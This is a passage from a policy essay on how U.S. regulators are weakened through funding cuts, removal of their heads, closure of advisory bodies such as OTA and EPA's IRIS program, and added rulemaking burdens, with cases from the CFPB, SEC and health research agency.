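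Congress replaced OFHEO in 2008 with an agency that sets its own charges. Two years later, the Senate Banking Committee's report on the law that created the CFPB cited OFHEO's experience as a reason to fund the new bureau outside the annual appropriations process.

Insulating the bureau from annual appropriations protects it even when it is wrong, and a lender with a fair complaint can't ask an appropriations committee to do anything about it.

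### The payday lenders' lawsuit

Payday lenders make small, short-term loans at annual interest rates that often reach several hundred percent. In 2017 the bureau issued a rule that a lender would need a borrower's permission to keep trying to withdraw money from the borrower's account after two failed attempts in a row, because each failed attempt can cost the borrower a bank fee. The payday lenders' trade group, the Community Financial Services Association of America, and a Texas lenders' group sued the bureau in 2018.

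In October 2022 the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected the lenders' other objections to the rule but struck it down because of the bureau's funding. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. The judges thought Congress had given up its power over appropriations twice, since the bureau takes its money from the Federal Reserve, which doesn't depend on appropriations either.

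The Supreme Court reversed the decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. The 2010 law did both. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the ruling let the bureau escape Congress's constitutional control over spending. In *The Real-World Realities Confronting the Court in Trump v. Slaughter*, Steele finds it odd that the Court allowed the bureau's funding because Congress had paid for the Post Office in a similar way in 1792, but had made the director removable because no agency like the bureau had existed before.

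Other parts of the financial industry did not want the payday lenders to win outright. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the National Association of Home Builders and the National Association of Realtors filed a brief that supported neither side. They warned of chaos in the housing market if the Court cast doubt on the bureau's existing rules. Mortgage lenders depend on those rules for legal protection. A lender that follows the bureau's standards for checking whether a borrower can repay, for example, is much harder to sue if the borrower later defaults. The bureau also calculates the weekly benchmark rate that lenders use to identify high-priced mortgages, which fall under stricter rules.

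The payday lenders lost the case but soon got much of what they wanted. The rule's compliance date arrived in March 2025, but the bureau, under new leadership, announced that it would not prioritize enforcing it.

### A lower cap

The 2010 law let the bureau's director request up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of about $4.98 billion, adjusted for rising labor costs. In July 2025 Congress reduced the share to 6.5 percent in a large tax and spending law that passed on Republican votes. After the labor cost adjustment of roughly 38 percent, the cap for fiscal 2025 fell from $823 million to $446 million, a cut of 46 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

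Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, advised that this did not qualify for the procedure that lets some budget bills pass with a simple majority, but the final cut did. That cut weakens the claim that Congress has no control over the bureau's money, although the procedure is available only occasionally and excludes most policy changes.

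The bureau requested $729 million for fiscal 2024 and had about 1,750 employees when Joe Biden left office a few months after that year ended. That is about $417,000 per employee. At that rate, the new cap of $446 million would pay for about 1,070 people. The cap therefore required a much smaller bureau, but not one as small as the Trump administration was planning.

### Layoffs and a refusal to ask for money

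Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director in February 2025 and told its staff to stop work. The National Treasury Employees Union sued, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction, warning that the administration was likely to destroy the agency before she could rule on the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold*. When appeals judges briefly narrowed the injunction, the bureau tried to lay off most of its staff, and the judges restored the order. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports that the planned cut was up to 90 percent.

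That August an appeals panel ruled two to one for Vought, but the layoffs did not go ahead. American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case* reports that the full court later set aside the panel's ruling.

The administration also tried to let the money run out. The 2010 law funds the bureau from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, which had been running losses since 2022 because it paid banks more in interest than it collected. After the payday lenders lost, a Harvard law professor argued that "earnings" must mean profit. Under that reading, if the Fed took in $150 billion and paid out $180 billion, it would have revenue but no earnings. Companies that the bureau was suing used the argument in their defense, and in November 2025 the Justice Department adopted it. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers who represent lenders, reported that Vought then told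 Congress he could not legally request funds from the Fed and expected the bureau to run out of money early in fiscal 2026. He did not ask Congress for money either.

In a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2025), Democratic senators told Vought that his only role was to request the money, not to question where it came from. On December 30, 2025, Judge Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in, and called the administration's reading "unsupported and transparent", according to Banking Dive. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) disagrees, arguing in part that her reading raises a new constitutional problem about appropriations. In September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon also ruled that the bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funds, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. Two other judges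 had already reached similar decisions, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

Vought obeyed Jackson's order but asked for less each quarter. He requested $145 million for the first quarter after the ruling and $75.8 million for the next, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vought Cuts Quarterly CFPB Funding Request by Almost Half* (2026). In its *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026), the CFPB asked for $51.7 million and gave compliance with the injunction as the reason. The three requests total about $273 million, far below even the reduced cap. Judges could order Vought to request money, but it is harder for them to decide how much a regulator needs.

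### The position in late 2026

In March 2026 the bureau produced a new plan that would leave it with about 556 employees. Its deputy director recommended the plan in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler 2026) as a more efficient way to keep meeting the bureau's legal obligations. News reports put the cut at two-thirds if they count from the staff at the end of the Biden administration, or 53 percent if they count from the smaller staff remaining in March.

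The plan would cut the supervision staff, who examine lenders, by 78 percent and the enforcement staff, who bring cases against them, by 63 percent, according to Banking Dive. Drug companies have a reason to defend the FDA reviewers who approve their products, but hardly any lender needs the CFPB's approval for anything. Mortgage companies want the CFPB's rules and benchmark rate, but producing them doesn't require many examiners.

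On June 19, 2026, the full appeals court in Washington refused to let the layoff plan take effect immediately and sent it back to Judge Jackson (D.C. Circuit, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026)). In July the union and the administration jointly asked her to pause the layoffs so that a new director could review them. The pause lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee. If the Senate doesn't confirm him, the pause ends on January 3, 2027, as Banking Dive reports.

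The bureau had justified the plan by saying it couldn't afford its staff under the new cap. But in July its chief financial officer told the judge that it had enough money to keep its current staff "indefinitely", as long as spending grew no faster than labor costs. By then it had about 1,100 employees, close to the number the lower cap would support at the old cost per head. A lack of money therefore no longer explains why it would need to halve its staff again.

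Employees may leave anyway, because in May the bureau ended most remote work and assigned everyone to a new headquarters with room for about 550 people, nearly the same number as in the layoff plan. Those in other cities had until mid-July to accept the move or lose their jobs.

The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson's nomination in September, 13 to 11, along party lines. He is an executive at the bank Capital One and was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports that Democrats consider him too close to the industry. The full Senate had not confirmed him by early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026) urged senators to do so. If the Senate doesn't vote before the new Congress meets in January, the president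 will have to submit a nominee to a Senate with a Democratic majority.

### What lenders sought and what the administration did

The payday lenders cited the bureau's funding when they asked judges to throw out a rule. A ruling in their favor could have stopped all the bureau's work, a risk they at least accepted. The large banking associations sought a milder change, asking Congress for years to replace the single director with a bipartisan commission, which would make policy less likely to reverse with each election. Some business groups also wanted annual appropriations. The 2025 law neither created a commission nor required annual appropriations.

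The administration tried to lay off up to 90 percent of the bureau's staff, and Vought said publicly that he wanted to close it. The clearest link between lenders and the administration is the argument about the Federal Reserve's losses, which lenders used in court before the Justice Department adopted it. This shows that the idea was already circulating among lenders, but not that they asked the administration to use it.

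The Chamber's support for Johnson has more than one possible explanation. A business lobby that wanted the bureau to disappear would have little need for a confirmed director, but Johnson would also decide whether to go ahead with the layoffs.

### Regulators that live on fees

Critics who want the CFPB on a normal budget often point to the SEC, whose spending Congress sets each year even though the agency collects fees. The annual vote also lets legislators block particular rules. In December 2015 they used the spending bill to bar the SEC from finishing a rule, opposed by business groups, that would have made companies disclose their political spending. They repeated the ban in later years. Congress did not have to repeal the SEC's authority to write such a rule or debate the rule's merits in a separate bill.

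Bank supervisors are funded by fees from the banks they examine, but those banks can switch to another supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and charges each one according to its size. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, left the Comptroller for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier to deal with. That office already relied on Washington Mutual for 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

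One such case can't show that fees cause leniency, because large banks differ from small ones in many other ways. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) separates the effect of fees from the effect of size by using thresholds in supervisors' fee schedules, where the rate on each additional dollar of assets changes. Suppose a bank pays $100 for each extra million dollars of assets up to $1 billion, and $50 for each extra million after that. The fee grows half as fast above $1 billion, although banks just below and just above that size are otherwise much alike. If supervisors are gentler with bigger banks only because of their size, leniency should increase smoothly past the threshold. If supervisors respond to fees, the increase should slow there.

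Kisin and Manela found that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid more in fees, allowing them to borrow more relative to their capital and to hold riskier assets. This is much better evidence than Countrywide's move. However, the method compares banks near the thresholds, so the findings may not apply to the largest ones. They also don't show that a regulator with an annual appropriation would be stricter, and OFHEO's experience suggests that such a regulator would face a different kind of pressure.

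### Firing the heads of agencies

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used similar wording for many other commissions.

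In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming they had done anything wrong. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts made the accountability argument on constitutional grounds. He reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and he must be able to fire them. He added that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more subservient to Congress.

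Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice and that the Constitution does not mention a removal power. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents could control them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, but that might leave the commission unable to act.

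The SEC's members are probably among the officials a president can now fire at will. The agency already has only three commissioners, all Republicans, as Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* notes. The Supreme Court's ruling also makes the banks' old request for a bipartisan CFPB commission nearly pointless, because a president could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor* (2026) observes.

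In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection from removal because of the country's tradition of independent monetary policy. But it said that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Congress therefore probably can't restore a regulator's independence by moving its work into the central bank. The statement concerns powers, not funding, so it leaves the 2024 ruling on the CFPB's funding intact.

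### Who can squeeze which budget

Together, *Slaughter* and *Seila Law* changed whom insulated funding protects an agency from, though neither changed how any agency gets its money. The CFPB's designers wanted a director whose funding neither lenders nor their allies in Congress could cut off, so they gave the director sole control over the annual funding request and limited the president's power to remove the director. Once that limit was gone, control over the request put the budget largely in the president's hands.

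| Regulator | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who can apply pressure most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO (until 2008) | The two companies it supervised | Congress, every year | Companies with allies on the appropriations committees |
| SEC | Fees on trades and filings | Congress, every year | Appropriations committees and whoever lobbies them |
| Comptroller of the Currency | The banks it examines | The agency | Large banks that can change supervisor |
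| CFPB | The Federal Reserve | The director, up to a legal cap | The president, through the director |

The president can now put pressure on all the surviving agencies in the table by replacing their leaders. An annual appropriation offers some protection, because Congress has voted a specific sum and a separate law restricts a president's power to withhold it. The CFPB had no annual appropriation, so its union and supporters had to rely on the 2010 law's requirement that the Federal Reserve transfer the amount the director finds "reasonably necessary".

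That law set a maximum for the bureau's funding but no minimum. Congress could add a minimum, as it did for the FDA's review budget, and require the Federal Reserve to pay it without waiting for a request. This would have stopped Vought from letting the money run out, but not from trying to fire the staff, since the FDA had layoffs in 2025 despite its minimum.

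## The claim that the regulator's findings are biased or unnecessary

Some public bodies only test things or review evidence and report their findings, which is also most of what an AI safety institute does. They cannot fine a company or delay its product. Opponents of such a body say that its findings are politically slanted and that others already do the same work, so the government can close it and lose nothing.

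The claims that a public body's findings are biased and that they are unnecessary weaken each other. If other bodies do the same work and reach the same answers, the findings are probably not biased. If they reach different answers, closing the public body removes a second opinion. An opponent can reply that the others cover the same subjects more fairly, but then has to show what the public body got wrong. Even a proven error may only justify changing how the body works, not closing it.

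### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that its members would not have to rely on the president's experts. The office had 143 permanent staff, the most the law allowed, and a budget of about $22 million in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 studies and papers. A board of six Republicans and six Democrats oversaw the work. After its first study, the office stopped recommending policies and only described options and their likely consequences.

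Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they began with Congress's own budget. Senator Connie Mack, who helped lead the effort against OTA, said that other congressional agencies or the National Academy of Sciences could do its job. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reports that Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that OTA's studies came out after Congress had already written the laws. Some Democrats agreed that OTA could go, including Senator Harry Reid, who called it "a luxury". *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (COSSA, 1995) records that the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment to save the office. The House had voted to move the work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped that plan. OTA closed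 on September 29, 1995.

The charge of bias was an old one. In 1977 even a prominent Democrat on the board accused its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, of using OTA for his own political purposes. The next director stopped board members from placing their aides on the staff. Then in 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later the secretary of defense, on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Carter thought the shield was too unlikely to work to be a basis for national policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of putting its wish to discredit the plan ahead of balanced analysis. OTA's director asked three experts to review the paper. They stood by it, and Heritage replied that all three had been unsympathetic to missile defense.

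Heritage had a point about procedure, because Carter had worked without the usual panel of outside advisers. But OTA's later reports on the shield, from 1985 and 1988, were also pessimistic. Heritage itself wrote that the office's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies.

Accounts differ on how much the missile reports mattered to the office's closure in 1995. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* describes Republicans who were still bitter about them. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that they were not the main reason. He points to the slow reports, the appeal of saying that Congress had abolished an entire agency, and above all the lack of support among ordinary members. Only committee leaders and the board could request a study, and many members who arrived in 1995 had never heard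 of the office.

The claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was weak. Ron Packard, the congressman in charge of the bill, admitted that OTA did good work but said that other agencies did the same thing. However, the Congressional Research Service used to count a two-week job as a major project, while an OTA study took 18 to 24 months. National Academies studies usually have to reach a single recommendation, and they often took longer than OTA's. By 2002 Congress was paying the GAO, its auditor, to try a technology assessment. The GAO had produced 16 by 2019, when Congress had it set up a new science division. Congress would hardly have paid for this if another agency had already been doing the work. It is much harder to show that Congress made worse decisions in the meantime.

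OTA's replacement has also been threatened with cuts. Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, reports that a House Republican bill would have cut the GAO's budget by 49 percent, and that the head of the GAO warned he would have to curtail its science work. Congress did not enact the cut. It also never repealed the law that created OTA, so supporters need only an appropriation to reopen the office. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final law left it out.

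Judging by the testimony, lobbying and lawsuits, industry did not campaign to close OTA. Companies had some reason to dislike it, since it had investigated the drug industry's finances in 1993. But neither Blair nor The New Atlantis blames companies for the closure, and the legislators who wanted it had their own reasons.

### The back-pain guideline

The same Congress nearly closed the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, and in that case there was an industry campaign. Congress had created the agency in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work. In 1995 it had 271 full-time-equivalent staff and a budget of $163 million, more than seven times OTA's. It spent about $6 million a year on guidelines for doctors, according to GAO testimony (Jaggar 1995, *Practice Guidelines*).

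In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on low back pain. Its panel included orthopedists, a radiologist, a chiropractor and a patient representative. They concluded that most uncomplicated back pain did not require surgery, and they found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together. No doctor had to follow the guideline, but surgeons feared that Medicare would stop paying for the operation and that private insurers would do the same.

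The surgeons responded by targeting the whole agency. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon, used his connection to a patient on the appropriations committee's staff to argue for ending the agency's funding. He also founded a nonprofit that lobbied against it. The North American Spine Society attacked the panel's methods, and a company that made screws for fusion operations asked a judge to block publication. Richard Deyo, who worked on the guideline, said that the conclusion on fusion "triggered a well-organized letter writing campaign to Congress" (Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*).

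Representative Henry Bonilla of Texas told the agency's head that reputable surgeons thought the study was biased, and that once such a perception was strong enough, "it may as well be real". By that standard, any group could prove a study biased by organizing enough letters against it.

The evidence mostly supported the panel. Later trials in Norway and Britain found that fusion did little better than intensive rehabilitation, although a Swedish trial found that it beat ordinary physical therapy.

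Critics had a better case when they questioned whether the agency's guidelines were useful. Doctors could already choose from more than 24,000 guidelines by over 75 organizations. Jaggar reported that primary care doctors made little use of the agency's earliest guidelines, and that one physician said the full version of a guideline took about five hours to read. The agency's guideline on depression was 327 pages long, while a large health plan's was 44 pages. But health plans told the GAO that they regularly used the agency's guidelines when they wrote their own. One of the agency's literature reviews could take nine months and cost $235,000, which few private groups could afford. The agency was already planning shorter guidelines on narrower topics.

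House Republicans also had motives unrelated to back surgery. They associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health plan, and the House Budget Committee accused it of advocacy and proposed to end its funding. In the summer of 1995 the House rejected an amendment to eliminate the agency's funding but approved only $65 million. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003) calls that cut "illusory", because House leaders had agreed before the vote to accept the Senate's higher figure. The final budget was $125 million, a cut of more than a fifth, and the agency reduced its existing research grants and contracts by a quarter.

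In 1996 the agency stopped writing guidelines. That June a House subcommittee cut another $19 million from its budget but restored it the same evening. Gaus (1996), the agency's head, credited the reversal to a show of support from the health care industry. So there were companies on both sides, since surgeons and device makers lose money when evidence counts against an operation, while insurers save money.

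The agency's new director, John Eisenberg, was a friend of Senator Bill Frist, a surgeon. When a House chairman asked in 1998 how many people's lives the research had improved, Eisenberg made the question a test for every project, and the agency began requiring grant recipients to plan how doctors would use their results. In December 1999 Congress renewed the agency's legal authority and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Managed Care's *Washington Watch* (1999) noted that the pending bill offered $250 million, far more than the agency had received before the surgeons' campaign, but steered the agency away from anything like guidelines.

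In June 2015 the House Appropriations Committee voted 30 to 21 for a bill that would have eliminated the agency (PCPCC, *Could AHRQ Really Be Eliminated?*, 2015). The agency survived, but in 2018 it lost the money for its public database of other organizations' guidelines, which had existed for over twenty years (Sender, *ECRI Institute Guidelines Trust*, 2019). In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy, then laid off many of the staff. These changes were part of the reorganization that also cut the FDA, so they don't tell us much about what doctors or companies thought of the agency's work.

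### The EPA's chemical assessments

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985. In more than 500 assessments, its scientists reviewed the research on a chemical and estimated how much a person could take in without harm, or how much each dose added to the risk of cancer. The assessments were not rules, but EPA offices and state governments used the figures to set pollution limits, so a stricter figure could cost a company a great deal.

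The industry's main scientific complaint is that IRIS combined too many cautious assumptions. Suppose rats show no harm from a daily dose of 30 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight. Assessors typically divide by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, and by ten a third time if the study was short. The safe daily dose for people is then 0.03 milligrams per kilogram. Each step is reasonable, but if the true factor at each step were three, the limit would be about 37 times too strict.

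Critics most often cite ethylene oxide, which hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilize medical equipment. IRIS concluded in 2016 that it was a more potent cause of cancer than scientists had thought. Critics object that the IRIS figure is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. That is a good reason to check the calculation, though a substance the body makes could still cause some cancers. In March 2026 the EPA itself argued that two of IRIS's statistical choices had made the figure up to five times too low, but a fivefold correction would still leave it at least 2,000 times below the natural level.

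Independent scientists agreed with some of the criticism. More than a decade ago, the National Academies faulted the organization, length and clarity of IRIS reviews. In 2011, for example, an Academies panel said a draft on formaldehyde did not properly explain how the program had chosen and weighed the studies. These are serious faults in a program that existed to produce evidence, but the panel recommended fixes. ProPublica notes that a later Academies report found "significant progress".

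Chemical companies wanted more than repairs to the IRIS assessments. In January 2025 the American Chemistry Council organized a letter in which more than 80 industry groups asked the new head of the EPA to stop regulators from relying on them. Republicans in Congress introduced industry-backed bills to bar the EPA from using the assessments in rules, permits and enforcement, but neither chamber voted on the bills. In February 2026 the council's president said it was "time to eliminate IRIS once and for all" (Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026)). These efforts clearly meet the test for an industry campaign.

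In July 2025 the administration went further than the letter had asked and announced that it would dismantle the EPA's research office, which housed IRIS. Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal* points out that the lobbyists had not asked for hundreds of scientists to lose or change their jobs. The EPA moved most of the IRIS staff to other work and has not published their finished report on PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals".

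The formal end came on April 27, 2026, in a memo by David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy administrator, titled *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). He told the EPA offices that write rules to produce their own assessments and to review past decisions that had used IRIS figures. He encouraged outside users to conduct similar reviews. The old assessments will stay online with a disclaimer. According to ProPublica, Fotouhi used to represent Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA says he has complied with all its ethics rules.

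Fotouhi's best argument is that an assessment involves judgments that depend on the law being applied, such as which group of people to protect, and that the offices applying those laws are better placed to make them. He adds that some staff in those offices complained of having little or no say in IRIS assessments, and that reconciling the figures with the offices' own legal requirements delayed new standards.

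The EPA used to defend the opposite arrangement. Its website said it had deliberately put IRIS in the research office to keep the findings impartial and independent of their use in regulation, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* notes. An office under pressure to set a lenient limit can now choose the assumptions that justify one. Two offices could also adopt different safe levels for the same chemical, which is the problem IRIS was meant to solve. Before 1996 the rule-writing offices did draft the assessments, but groups from across the agency had to agree on the result.

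### Why some bodies survived

| | OTA | Health care research agency | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size before the attack | 143 permanent staff, $22 million | 271 full-time equivalents, $163 million | Dozens of scientists |
| Main users | Committee leaders in Congress | Health plans, hospitals and researchers | EPA offices and state governments |
| Organized industry opponents | None known | Spine surgeons and a device maker | More than 80 industry groups |
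| Who could end it | Congress | Congress | The EPA's leadership |
| Result | Closed in 1995 | Survived without its guidelines | Ended in 2026 |

The two cases from 1995 make the most useful comparison because the same Congress decided both. It closed OTA, even though OTA was much smaller and had no organized industry opponent. Neither OTA's low cost nor its record of saving money protected it. The saving from closing it was mainly symbolic. The New Atlantis reports that Congress saved several hundred million dollars on Social Security computers by using options from a single OTA study, enough to run the office for more than a decade.

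The health agency had users outside Congress who were willing to lobby for it. OTA's users were a few dozen legislators, and many lost their chairmanships when the majority changed. Both parties praised OTA's neutrality, but few members would fight for the office. John Gibbons, who had run it for 14 years, explained, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Users also can't defend work they never see, so the American AI safety institute may lose supporters now that it has stopped publishing reports.

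But the health agency differed from OTA in other ways that might explain its survival equally well. It paid for research at outside institutions, which would have lost their grants if it had closed. The Senate was willing to fund it. It could also give up its guidelines, which took less than 4 percent of its budget, and keep its other work, whereas OTA produced hardly anything except reports.

Many users, including states and foreign governments, relied on IRIS, but they had no say in the decision to end it. Congress had never written IRIS into law, so the EPA's leadership could end it without a vote. Wide use also created opponents, because each figure could feed into dozens of rules and permits. Gray, Gusmano and Collins similarly argue that the strategies that made health research more visible and more consequential explain both the research agency's budget successes and its near-demise.

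A finding that hurts one well-organized group is dangerous to the agency that publishes it, for the reason Stigler gave. Each spine surgeon stood to lose a large part of their income, while each patient or taxpayer stood to gain very little. The surgeons destroyed the guideline program, but the agency survived. The Incidental Economist's *Why a lot of important research is not being done* describes a similar attack on a federal injury research center after its work on guns angered the gun lobby. The center survived, but gun research became nearly impossible to fund. The article adds that the fight over back pain also left researchers wary of that subject. An agency can therefore keep its staff and budget but lose the work that provoked the attack, and a count of closures would miss that loss.

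These three cases are too few to show which of the differences mattered most, and they are famous because the public bodies involved were attacked. To learn how dangerous it is for a public body to publish an unwelcome finding, one would need to know how many published findings that cost an industry money and were not attacked.

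## Adding to the regulator's work: comments, lawsuits and analysis requirements

An agency whose staff lose a fifth of their time to lawsuits and paperwork gets a fifth less done, even if its budget stays the same. In rulemaking, the extra work comes from long comments, court challenges and requirements for economic analysis.

Delaying a rule saves money for the firms it would burden. If a rule would cost an industry $80 million a year, a six-month delay saves $40 million, enough to cover a large legal bill. Firms save the same amount whether their objections are right or wrong, so their motive is weak evidence about the merits.

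### How an American rule gets made

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and state its reasons. The White House budget office also reviews significant rules, normally once before the proposal and again before the final rule. An executive order of February 2025 extended this review to independent agencies such as the SEC, which had been exempt.

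| Step | What the agency must do | How outsiders can add hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Study the problem and estimate costs and benefits | Request meetings and send in data |
| White House review of the proposal | Answer officials' questions | Urge those officials to seek changes |
| Public comment | Read everything that arrives | Submit long comments and studies, or ask for more time |
| Final rule | Answer every significant comment, and propose the rule again if it changes too much | Raise more issues, each of which needs an answer |
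| White House review of the final rule | Defend the text or revise it | Lobby the budget office again |
| After publication | Defend the rule on its written record | Ask the agency to reconsider, or sue |

The possibility of a lawsuit adds work to all the earlier steps. Judges look at what the agency wrote at the time, so one unanswered comment can lead a court to overturn a rule years later. Careful staff therefore write each answer expecting that a judge may read it.

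### The shareholder voting rule

In August 2010 the SEC voted three to two to make it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. Until then, a shareholder who wanted to challenge the board's candidates had to send voters a separate set of documents. The new rule let investors who had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years put candidates on the company's ballot, for up to a quarter of the seats. Companies could not win by disputing the agency's authority, as they might in a *Loper Bright* case, because the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed that July, expressly authorized such a rule.

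They disputed its economics instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued in September 2010, and the SEC put the rule on hold. In July 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down. Securities law obliges the SEC to consider a rule's effect on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation", and Ginsburg (2011), in *Bus. Roundtable v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*, wrote that it had failed to do so adequately. The opinion faults the SEC on several counts:

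- **Costs.** The SEC suggested that directors might choose not to fight shareholders' candidates, with no evidence that directors ever hold back. The Chamber had told it that recent contests cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones.
- **Benefits.** The SEC relied on two weak studies and dismissed others. One of those it dismissed found that companies where dissidents won seats did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers over the next two years.
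- **Consistency.** It assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it counted the benefits and rarely when it counted the costs.
- **Special interests.** It did not properly answer the warning that union and public pension funds could threaten a nomination to win concessions that other shareholders would pay for.

The missing cost estimate would not have been difficult to produce. The SEC expected shareholders to use the rule at 51 companies a year, and multiplying that by the Chamber's lowest and highest costs per company gives a range of $41 million to $714 million. But a range that wide would hardly have shown whether the rule was worthwhile, because nobody had a comparable figure for the value of better boards.

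Legal scholars have criticized the decision. Jill Fisch argues in *The Long Road Back* that the rule was flawed, but not for lack of cost-benefit analysis. Bruce Kraus and Connor Raso write in *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the SEC may have volunteered for this kind of analysis decades earlier, which they describe in retrospect as "a suicide mission".

The SEC did not appeal. It kept a companion change, which nobody had challenged, that let shareholders propose a nomination procedure at individual companies. Nine years later, 76 percent of S&P 500 companies had voluntarily adopted some version of the procedure, according to *Enhancing SEC Rulemaking Through Rigorous Economic Analysis*, by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. So the procedure was probably less harmful than the plaintiffs had said, though its adoption also fits their argument that each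 company should decide for itself.

### Whether the SEC slowed down

In March 2012 the SEC's lawyers and economists issued new guidance for its rule writers. Each rule now needs a stated justification, a baseline describing the world without it, a discussion of reasonable alternatives, and an analysis of the economic consequences. Economists also join rulemaking early instead of adding a section at the end. The guidance still applied in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Economic Analysis*.

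The SEC had few people to do this work. Treasury & Risk reported in 2012 that the agency's rulemaking had "ground to a near-halt", with 24 economists working full-time on cost-benefit analysis for dozens of proposals, including 28 unfinished Dodd-Frank rules. Congress sets the SEC's budget, so the agency could not hire more economists by raising its fees. The economics division had about 60 people in total, according to Economists Incorporated's *Increased Role for Economics at the SEC*, but it also had other duties.

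The extra work also produced less than the guidance suggested it would. Contractors for the SEC's inspector general (2013) examined 12 later rules and concluded that all of them followed the guidance's spirit and intent, although only one rule quantified its benefits.

It is harder to say how much the ruling slowed the agency. Geoffroy and Lee (2021), in *The Role of Academic Research in SEC Rulemaking*, examined 176 proposed and 181 final rules from 2007 to 2017. They found that the SEC proposed fewer rules after the ruling, but say they cannot show the ruling was the cause. Dodd-Frank had required a burst of new rules, and the number would have fallen anyway. Other agencies were slow too. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2013), regulators had written only 38 percent of all 398 Dodd-Frank rules by June 2013. Most of those agencies were not parties to the case.

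Any slowdown was temporary. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2024), a research group that thought the SEC was moving too fast, counted 34 major final rules under Gary Gensler, who became chairman in 2021, 36 percent more than the average for his three most recent predecessors. Even with more economists, the SEC still lost in court. In 2023 another appeals court threw out its rule on share buybacks because the agency had not properly answered comments suggesting how to measure the rule's economic effects.

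### Who takes part

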